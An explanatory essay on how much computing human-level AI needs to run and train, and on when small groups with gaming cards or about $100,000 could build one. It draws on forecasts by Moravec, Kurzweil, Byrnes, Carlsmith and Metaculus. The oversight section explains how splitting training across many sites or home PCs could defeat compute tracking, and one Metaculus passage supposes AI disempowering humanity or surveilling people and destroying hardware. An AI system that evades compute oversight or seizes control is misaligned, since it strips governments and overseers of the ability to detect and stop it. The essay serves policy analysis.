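# Human-level AI on modest hardware, and what neuromorphic chips and peer computing networks would change

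## What the claim says and the quantities behind it

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do, and learn to do, essentially any cognitive task that a capable person can. The companies with the most capable models train them in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Some forecasters nevertheless expect that within about two decades a person or a small group will be able to have human-level AI on modest hardware. Modest hardware here means equipment that anyone can buy or rent without special access, from one gaming PC up to about $100,000 of machines or rented time.

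"Have" can mean three things here. The group might run a model someone else trained, train one from scratch on its own machines, or join many other owners in lending their computers to a single training run over ordinary internet connections.

### Running, training and pooling

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Training sets the weights. In the simplest case, the computer gives the model an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this for an enormous number of examples. Running the model, called inference, uses the weights to produce an answer or an action without changing them.

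In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) writes that a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. GPUs are graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. If human-level systems follow the same pattern, a small group could run one long before it could train one. The group would need a copy of the model's weights, which a company might publish or someone might steal.

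Conversely, a small group could train its own system but have nobody else's to run if somebody published a very efficient training method while every company kept its weights secret. A network of a hundred thousand gaming PCs has far more computing power than any one member, so it might complete a training run that no member could. It would still fail if the method needed machines to exchange data faster than home connections allow, even if one very good machine could do the job alone. A network could also train a model too large for any of its members to run.

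Training a human-level system may take far more computing than running one, but estimates of the ratio differ widely. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) compares two ratios. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. The matching ratio for AI, which Byrnes takes from the writer Holden Karnofsky and believes to be an extrapolation from language models, is several hundred million. At a ratio near 20, a group with twenty machines that can each run a human-level system could in principle train one in a year. At several hundred million, the same group would need millions of years. Byrnes says he has no good explanation for the gap. The low ratio assumes an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a child, and nobody has built one.

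### What one gaming card can do

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on a pair of numbers that the computer stores in something like scientific notation. Work is measured in FLOP, and speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A system needs a certain speed to run fast enough to be useful. Training it takes a certain total number of FLOP, which a fast computer reaches in weeks and a slow one in centuries. Joe Carlsmith uses FLOP/s as his main measure in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* to match the human brain, but he warns that it is a narrow measure because computers also need memory and memory bandwidth.

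Byrnes uses the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, as a yardstick. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 4090* page lists a speed of 83 trillion operations a second (8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s), 24 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of 450 watts.

The card's memory size determines whether a model fits on it. A weight in the common 16-bit format takes two bytes, so 24 gigabytes hold at most 12 billion weights, and somewhat fewer in practice because the computation needs working space. According to Barnett, the best open-weight models, those whose developers publish the weights, take up about one terabyte, which would fill the memory of more than forty such cards. Training a model takes more memory than running it because the computer must also store information on how to correct each weight.

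Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can fetch data from its memory. The RTX 4090 reads its memory over 384 parallel lines, each carrying 21.2 billion bits a second, for a total of just over one terabyte (10¹² bytes) a second, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Review*. For a single user, this number often matters more than the FLOP/s. A language model writes one fragment of a word at a time, and if it uses all its weights for every fragment, the card must fetch all of them each time. Such a model can therefore produce at most about 42 fragments a second if it fills the card's 24 gigabytes. At 16 bits per weight, with one multiplication and one addition for each weight, that takes about 10¹² FLOP/s, or little more than 1% of what the card can do.

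Training avoids most of this waiting. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* explained that a training run processes many positions in a text at once, so each weight is used in many calculations once it has been fetched. Running a model for one person doesn't allow this reuse. A faster processor alone would therefore do little for someone who runs a model at home, but a chip with its memory closer to its arithmetic units might help a good deal.

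### From one card to a training run

An RTX 4090 at full speed does about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year (about 31.6 million seconds). Dividing any training run's total FLOP by this figure gives its size in card-years.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. It labels the estimate low-precision and bases it on the hardware and the length of the run. Rounded to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 7,600 card-years. One card running for the forecast's full two decades would complete less than 1/300 of that computation. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 190,000 card-years.

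These figures assume that the card runs at its advertised speed, which no real training run sustains because chips sit idle during memory transfers, communication with other chips, and repairs. The cost estimates in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 treaty proposal, assume that chips do useful work at half their peak rate, which would double both counts. Gaming cards joined over the internet would probably run at less than half their peak rate.

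The card-year counts also need a downward correction, because the 83 trillion operations a second are for 32-bit numbers and AI training mostly uses shorter ones. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090* page lists 165 trillion for 16-bit numbers, which would halve the card-years and roughly cancel the loss from idle time. It also lists 661 trillion for the card's tensor cores, circuits that multiply tables of low-precision numbers. At that rate, with no idle time, training GPT-4 would still take nearly 1,000 card-years. The counts could therefore be several times too high or too low without changing the conclusion for today's methods.

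The gap can also be measured in money. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100s, NVIDIA's data-centre chips of that generation, and cost $490 million, though it cautions that the estimate rests on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. At the rental prices in the same analysis, $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, $100,000 buys about 50,000 H100-hours. If those hours were as productive as Grok 4's, they would yield about 10²³ FLOP, equivalent to about 40 years of computing on one RTX 4090 and a two-hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. The electricity alone would be too expensive for a group trying to repeat GPT-4's training on gaming cards, since 7,600 cards would use about 30 gigawatt-hours in a year, worth at least $2.4 million at Epoch AI's lowest price.

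Large companies don't have this difficulty. OpenAI's original GPT-4 training run took 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size each month, or about one every 32 hours.

The training version of the claim depends on much better hardware and methods. Together they would have to improve 190,000-fold to fit a training run of Grok 4's size on one gaming card for one year, which means doubling about every 14 months for twenty years. To fit the run into $100,000 of rented computing time, they would have to improve about 5,000-fold over the same period, doubling roughly every 20 months. Neither Grok 4 nor GPT-4 is human-level by the definition above, and nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a system that is. It may take far more than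 these runs or far less.

### Why it matters for oversight

Many proposals for overseeing AI assume that dangerous systems need large, visible data centres. People can copy data, algorithms and finished weights at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical goods that few factories can make. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* builds on this contrast. It argues that training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips, which nobody can buy or use inconspicuously, and that governments can withhold chips from particular buyers and inspectors can count them. A United Nations brief (2025) makes much the same case for verification through computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition of states cap the total FLOP of a training run, locate existing chips and track new ones. Runs below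 a set size would need no approval. It considers this practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of such a regime, accepts that it would likely become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Oversight would run into trouble well before that point. If someone trained a dangerous model in a data centre and the weights got out, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster able to run it, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Pooling chips across sites also makes training harder to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s. Inspectors could look for one site of that size, until better methods let a developer split the run among twenty sites with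 5,000 chips each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists the loss of the ability to detect a run or shut it down among the likely results of decentralised training. Still, a building with 5,000 H100s is conspicuous, and splitting a run among single gaming PCs in people's homes would be a much bigger step than splitting it among twenty such buildings.

Byrnes argues that a small group's system could matter even if data centre owners have far stronger ones. Whether a system could help to make a new pandemic depends on its absolute capability, and the owners of stronger systems may fail to use them for protection because they coordinate poorly, because they lack interest or because attack is easier than defence. His argument is strongest where attack is easier, and weaker in fields where defenders can use their extra computing power to fix vulnerabilities first.

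### What counts as human-level

Forecasters define human-level AI differently, and the choice of definition moves the date by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers then checked and revised, compare two answers from one large survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. The 69-year gap is more than three times as long as the two decades in the claim. Even with one definition, the wording of the survey question shifted the estimates by ten to 15 years. Definitions do not account for all of the disagreement, as Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, looking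 at the same data, often disagree widely about when such systems will arrive.

The definition should also include speed. A gaming PC that takes a month to do an hour of human thinking runs a human-level system only in a technical sense, and hardware forecasts mean little unless they include a speed.

An easier definition of human-level AI can also imply a larger machine. Byrnes sets a high bar, the ability to invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He compares his estimate with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that sets a much lower bar, yet the forecasters there expected the system to need far more computing power than he did. He tentatively suggests that a very large language model, similar to those of 2023 but bigger, might pass the lower bar through sheer size, whereas a system of von Neumann's ability would need new ideas, which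 he expects would let it run with little computing power. If he is right, a forecaster using the easier definition should expect human-level AI sooner and on bigger machines.

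## Forecasts that small groups will reach human-level AI

Forecasters who expect cheap human-level AI predict different events. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil predicted when an ordinary computer would match the brain's computing power. Steven Byrnes predicts when somebody will find a new kind of algorithm. Metaculus forecasters have estimated the probability that someone will train a human-level system for $100,000 or less.

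### Moravec, Kurzweil and the price of a brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's, because roboticists like him had already written programs that do roughly the retina's job. Such a program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina makes about a million detections ten times a second, so matching it takes about 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of about 3 × 10¹² ordinary instructions a second, about a thirtieth of the estimate. The check works only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess,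 which Moravec thought plausible but could not measure.

Moravec expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second before 2030. He didn't think anyone would build a human-like machine much earlier on a supercomputer, because nobody would use a $20 million computer to do what any person can do. Such machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in the robot, to do the learning, and the manufacturer to copy the result into each robot. His forecast is therefore about running human-level AI on cheap hardware, and it doesn't include a way for a small group to train its own.

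In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain grew a hundredfold over his career. In 1974 he counted switching operations in the brain and got 10¹² a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³, which he expected in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. His predicted date hardly changed, because the price of computing had begun to fall faster. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought instead that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

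Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, counted connections between neurons. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay of 2001, multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. In an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he lowered the figure to 10¹⁶ and kept the date. Both versions fit the same formula to a century of machines:

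S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Here S is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys. The year appears in an exponent of an exponent, so S doubles faster over time, and by 2023 it doubles every 11 months. Because S grows so fast, an error in the brain estimate changes the predicted date only slightly. The appendix also gives a figure of 10¹⁹ calculations a second for simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection. That is a thousand times the brain estimate, but the formula reaches it only about eight years later.

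Computers reached the speed Moravec forecast on time. The RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, does 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second on 32-bit numbers and twice that on 16-bit ones. The match is rough, because a graphics card is less flexible than the general-purpose machines whose instructions he counted, and a PC with this card costs more than $1,000. Moravec put the computing power available to a robotics program in 1998 at 500 million instructions a second. Speed doubled about 17 times in the 24 years between that figure and the RTX 4090, or once every 17 months.

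Moravec's forecast came true for speed but not for memory. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, or 100 terabytes in total. The RTX 4090 holds 24 gigabytes, about 4,000 times less. He had also noticed that computers throughout history had roughly one byte of memory for each instruction they could run per second, and that machines with much less seemed fast but could run only small programs. The RTX 4090 has one byte for every 3,500 operations per second. Moravec may, however, have overestimated how much memory the task needs.

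Even if the RTX 4090 had cost only $1,000, the hardware of 2022 would have been three to six years behind Kurzweil's forecast. At that price, the card's 32-bit speed would match his formula's figure for 2016, and its fastest low-precision speed, 6.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would match the figure for 2019. The second comparison is fairer to him, since he assumed the simple arithmetic that neural networks use.

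No human-level AI runs on such a card. That doesn't refute Moravec or Kurzweil, because both expected human-level AI to need more than the hardware. Moravec compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills and thought it would cover the last peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048. In a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines running 10¹⁴ instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and hoped to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its design. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis of the book's argument, he expected hardware and software together to let computers pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s, still three years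 away. AI Impacts argues that Kurzweil shows knowledge of the brain is growing fast but never puts that growth in years or compares it with the hardware, so his argument doesn't show that the two will arrive together.

### Yudkowsky's objection and his 1995 computer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects using the brain's computing to predict when human-level AI will arrive. In a published conversation (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), he compares computing to power consumption. Brains and computers both use watts, but he argues that the processes behind the two figures are so different that nobody could work out one from the other. He expects the same to prove true of computing once people know how the first human-level AI works.

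Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, also presents Moravec as a failed forecaster. In an imaginary debate, a character named Moravec predicts strong AI by about 2010. Scott Alexander gives the same date in his essay *Biological Anchors* and adds that computers reached the power Moravec had projected for 2010 two years early, without human-level AI. The date is unfair to Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 home machine to do so by 2030. He later said nobody would use such a supercomputer for an artificial person. Yudkowsky's criticism of the method is stronger, because the arrival of the computing power did not show when the software would follow.

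Yudkowsky's estimate of the hardware needed is far lower than Moravec's. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked him how much could be gained on existing machines from better algorithms alone. Yudkowsky's reply, quoted in Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, was that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought human programmers might level off at human-level AI on a home computer from 1995, but he didn't know whether they would take a hundred years or a thousand to get fairly close to that limit.

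The remark is about a limit, not about the next two decades. Byrnes knows of no written argument for it. He did find an objection to the part about the 286, that even a few operations on every pixel of a live video would exceed the chip's speed. He also doubts that its 16 megabytes of memory could hold enough knowledge of the world. The only evidence against the 1995 computer is that people have failed so far. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* points out that desktop computers of the late 1990s were about as powerful as the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer with 8 megabytes of memory that ran at 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. Almost any programmer who wanted such a machine this century has had one, and nobody has built human-level AI on it. The RTX 4090 is about half a million times faster than the Cray-1. Twenty-five years of failure is good evidence that the task isn't easy, but weak evidence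 about what people could do in several centuries.

### Byrnes's forecast

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the clearest recent forecast that small groups will train human-level AI themselves. Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that a new kind of AI would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050, and added that nobody really knows. His definition is demanding. One example he gives of what current systems can't do is writing a business plan, founding the company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He believes that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never do this, and that a learning algorithm closer to the brain's will.

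Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming card could run the new system at human speed and also train it from scratch. Once the method is known, he expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train one. He also thinks training would take less than a thousandth of the computing that companies used to train language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 nearly eight years at its 32-bit speed and about one year at its fastest low-precision speed. Byrnes says that training on a single card might take "many months", which is consistent with these figures only if the algorithm suits low-precision arithmetic or needs even less than 2 × 10²² FLOP.

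In practice he expects researchers to use about ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At the rental price given earlier, about $2 an hour for each chip, that would cost around $7,000. If he has underestimated the computing needed by a factor of ten, training would still cost less than $100,000. If he has underestimated it by a factor of a thousand, only well-funded companies could afford it.

Byrnes defends both ends of his range mostly with historical examples. He won't rule out 2030 because GPT-4 came only five years after the first large language models appeared in 2018, even though companies had to build huge data centres and train a generation of specialists. A method that needs neither could develop faster. He won't rule out 2050 because simple ideas sometimes take decades to find, as happened with wheels on suitcases and the modern theory of causal inference, which researchers use to judge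 when data show that one thing causes another. These examples show that either a short or a long wait is possible, but not which is more likely. The range comes from his impression of how far researchers have got.

Byrnes also expects the new method to look unimpressive until at most two years before it surpasses people at nearly everything. He thinks getting from the first stage to the second could take between zero and 30 person-years of research. If he is right, the usual signs of progress, such as rising test scores or sales, would do little to narrow the range, because they track language models.

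### Odds on a $100,000 budget

On 19 March 2025, the Metaculus user Haiku opened a question with a fixed budget and deadline, *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?* (Haiku, 2025). By November 2025, the combined forecast from only 13 people was 5%.

The play-money site Manifold has a market that copies the title and rules of the Metaculus question. The answer is yes if somebody trains a human-level system before 1 January 2040 on hardware that individuals can buy, and the hardware and electricity together cost no more than $100,000 in 2025 dollars. The total includes the full market price of the hardware at the time, but not salaries or the experiments that lead up to the final run. Rented cloud machines are not allowed. Specialised hardware, such as analog chips that compute with continuous voltages, is allowed if it is for sale.

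A yes is much easier because the group may start from an open-weight model and only fine-tune it, that is, train it a little further, as long as somebody else made the model and it is clearly below human level. A company could spend $1 billion on a model that falls just short of human level and publish the weights, and a hobbyist could then fine-tune it to human level for a few thousand dollars. That would count as yes, although almost all the computing would have taken place in a data centre. Running a finished human-level model at home would not count, however cheap it was, because the question is only about training.

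Metaculus will cancel the question if AI wipes out or disempowers humanity before anyone has met the conditions. It will also do so if an advanced AI system stops small groups from building their own, for example by watching everyone or destroying the hardware. The 5% therefore applies only to futures in which neither happens. Someone who expects the first human-level AI to take control soon after it appears could give any probability without contradicting themselves.

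On Manifold, the same question stood at 54% in July 2025 and at 56% in a copy of the market from November, with about ten traders and very little play money at stake. Two groups of about a dozen people gave 5% and 56% for the same event, so an outsider can learn little from either number. The rules are more useful than the odds because they show how many details a forecaster has to settle before "cheap hardware" has a definite meaning.

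### The first date plus a lag

Far more people have forecast when human-level AI will arrive regardless of cost than when small groups will reach it. In autumn 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus had a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The median in the survey of researchers was later, at 2047, for machines that outperform people at every task. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors*.

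None of these dates says when a small group could do the same. Moravec could treat the two dates as one because he assumed that human-like machines would have to wait for $1,000 hardware. Companies have since proved him wrong about the money. Training Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million, so the first human-level system may well appear on hardware that no small group could afford. The date for small groups is then the first date plus the time it takes for the cost to fall:

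small-group date = first date + h × log₂(first cost / affordable cost)

Here h is the time it takes for the cost of training a system of the same ability to halve. The table shows when a small group with $100,000 to spend could train its own system if the first one appears in November 2030. It covers two cases, a first system that costs as much as Grok 4 and one that costs $10 billion.

| Cost of the first system | Cost halves every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
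|---|---|---|---|
| $490 million | late 2036 | early 2043 | 2055 |
| $10 billion | early 2039 | 2047 | 2064 |

The halving times are assumptions, and they affect the result more than the price of the first system does. The cost of the cheaper system would have to halve about every nine months to meet Metaculus's deadline of 2040. If the first system arrived in 2047, the survey's median, no halving time would be short enough. A low figure like 5% is therefore compatible with human-level AI arriving early, at least if the small group has to do all the training itself.

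Running a system has its own lag, because the group needs the weights and machines that can handle the system. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* reports a January 2023 Metaculus forecast of the computing speed needed to run a human-level system five years after its first demonstration. The median of 108 forecasters was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about the speed of 3,600 RTX 4090s. If the median is right, five years would not be enough to bring the system to a gaming PC unless chips improved enormously. Byrnes thinks the median is more than 3,000 times too high, and if he is right, the lag for running could be close to zero.

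The first human-level system could change how fast costs fall. On Metaculus, 357 forecasters expect a superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general one, with a range from eight months to almost ten years. Superintelligent systems could presumably find cheaper training methods far faster than people do, which would shorten every lag in the table. Governments or companies might also use them to keep powerful chips away from small groups, which might then never catch up.

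The lag disappears if the first human-level system runs on modest hardware, as Byrnes expects. He argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones. A university group or startup that found a much better algorithm might reach human level on the machines it already had, because rewriting the program for a giant cluster takes work and investment.

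The first commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* disagrees. The commenter argues that early versions of a new method are inefficient, and that somebody with a large cluster can make up for this with more computing. The commenter expects a much bigger cluster to produce a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Go offers some evidence. The commenter estimates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would have needed 30 to 300 times more computing to go from the level of a skilled player to well beyond the best human. If other abilities improve with computing in the same way, systems trained on large clusters would pass human level first.

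The commenter is more convincing about who would come first, because large companies already have giant clusters and could try a promising published method within months. They would lose that advantage if the inventor kept the method secret. But if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, small groups would have human-level AI soon after the large companies did, and a lag of a year or two hardly matters to a forecast that spans two decades.

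## How much computing a running human-level AI needs

Nobody can measure how much computing a human-level AI needs to run, because nobody has built one. The brain is the only known system that can do everything a capable person can, so most estimates start from it.

The most thorough of these estimates comes from Carlsmith (2020), who interviewed more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the brain performs. He compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying only an old bridge across the same river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, the brain can show how much computing is enough with the right software, but not the minimum. Carlsmith doesn't estimate how hard it would be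 to create that software.

He considers four methods:

- The mechanistic method counts the signals that pass between brain cells and the arithmetic needed to imitate each one.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, at least roughly, and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method compares the brain's energy supply with the least energy that physics allows for computation.
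- The communication method starts from how fast the brain moves information around.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method.

### Counting spikes

A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre to its synapses. When a spike arrives at a synapse, it makes the receiving neuron slightly more or slightly less likely to fire. Carlsmith assumes that a process inside a cell matters to thinking only if it changes the signals that the cell sends. A model can then skip most of the cell's chemistry, as long as it gets the signals right. The computing needed to pass on the signals is

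FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total.

How often neurons spike is harder to estimate. Recordings from living animals usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, but electrodes may pick up the most active cells and miss the quiet ones. Carlsmith puts more trust in estimates based on the brain's energy supply. Spikes use a lot of energy, and a 2003 calculation by Lennie put the average in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at 0.16 spikes a second. At 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Carlsmith therefore assumes 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Many older estimates assumed about 100, which is the main reason they came out higher. Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, for example, allowed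 200 for each connection, and would have been 10¹⁴ if it had allowed one.

For the FLOP per spike, Carlsmith's low figure is one. The computer adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, and it doesn't need to multiply because a spike either arrives or doesn't. His high figure is 100. That covers an estimate of 40 FLOP by Sarpeshkar, who wanted to model how the effect of each spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and it leaves some room for processes that nobody has accounted for. The two ends of the range are then

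low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes a second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

high: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike a second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Open Philanthropy's summary of the report puts this at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, needs roughly the upper figure per neuron. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to find that much detail unnecessary. The estimate must also cover learning, because a system that can't learn new tasks doesn't match the brain. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits into the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow, but he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. Other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue,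 are mostly slower and less precise than spikes, and he doubts that they add much to the total.

The range could still be too low. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, and each update may take several FLOP. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues used a seven-layer artificial neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of a single neuron. Running a network like that for every neuron in the brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The range could also be too high, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so a program may not need to model them one by one. Evolution also could never redesign the brain from scratch, so a program may be able to do the same work with less computation. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger, though he notes that it is generally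 easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

### Checks by other methods

The functional method gives a much wider range, spanning a factor of 100 million, so it can't settle much. Moravec estimated 10⁹ calculations a second for the retina based on detecting edges and movement, but the retina also does other things, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately take roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. In Open Philanthropy's summary, scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second from Moravec's figure and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s from the neural networks.

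Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see. A neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To extend this to the whole brain, he guessed how much of the brain does comparable work and how much more computing a network would need to recognise pictures as well as people do. His most demanding guesses, 0.003% to 0.03% of the brain and a factor of 1,000, give 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls these guesses "very made-up", but takes the result as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.

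The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's roughly 20 watts could do about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The brain's abilities could in principle require more than this, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOP and a computation can in theory erase very few bits. Several of the experts were still confident that the true requirement is far lower.

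Carlsmith didn't check the communication estimates in detail. In one, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared how much information can move around in the brain and in a V100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip. His comparison suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts used the ratio of communication to arithmetic in eight supercomputers and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 12 RTX 4090 graphics cards at their 32-bit speed. Carlsmith also guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for the signals at synapses, and two cards would be enough at their fastest low-precision speed. A small group can afford 12 cards or two, but Carlsmith's figures assume a computer with all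 the memory and memory bandwidth it needs.

Later papers have not replaced Carlsmith's estimate. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his figure of 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, from a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It explains that there is no standard answer because researchers disagree about which events in the brain count as operations. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) arrives at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸, but it assumes that neurons fire at their maximum rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. At one spike a second, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, close to Carlsmith's figure.

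### Byrnes's route to one graphics card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes lowers all three terms in Carlsmith's multiplication. He thinks 10¹⁴ is a much better guess than 10¹⁵ for the number of synapses. He says the higher figure comes from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that rounded several values up and assumed every neuron has as many synapses as the cortex's large cells. He also thinks 0.1 spikes a second is more likely than one. Multiplying these estimates gives 10¹³ spikes through synapses a second, though he allows for up to 10¹⁴.

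Byrnes then counts one FLOP per spike instead of up to 100. In one model of cortical neurons that he finds plausible, a branch of the neuron fires if several neighbouring synapses receive spikes together, and the cell responds if any of its branches fires. A computer can do this with the logical operations AND and OR, which take less computation than arithmetic on decimal numbers. Byrnes suspects that synapses do other things as well, so he doesn't go below one FLOP per spike. The upper end of his estimate is then 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, only slightly more than an RTX 4090 can do.

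Byrnes thinks even this estimate is too high, because it is based on imitating the brain's parts. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps. It could also simulate a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated calculator multiply them. The answer would be the same, but the laptop would take far longer because it would have to keep track of thousands of transistors and wires. Byrnes argues that a model of neurons is like the simulated calculator. A programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a graphics card.

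In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly on a PC needed a 3-gigahertz machine, a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, people were already playing the same games on 25-megahertz PCs with less exact software. These programs sometimes needed a fix for a particular game and didn't always get every pixel right, but the games were still easily recognizable. Another program simulated each transistor of much older machines, and in 2011 even the fastest PC couldn't run it quickly enough to play *Pong*, a game from 1972.

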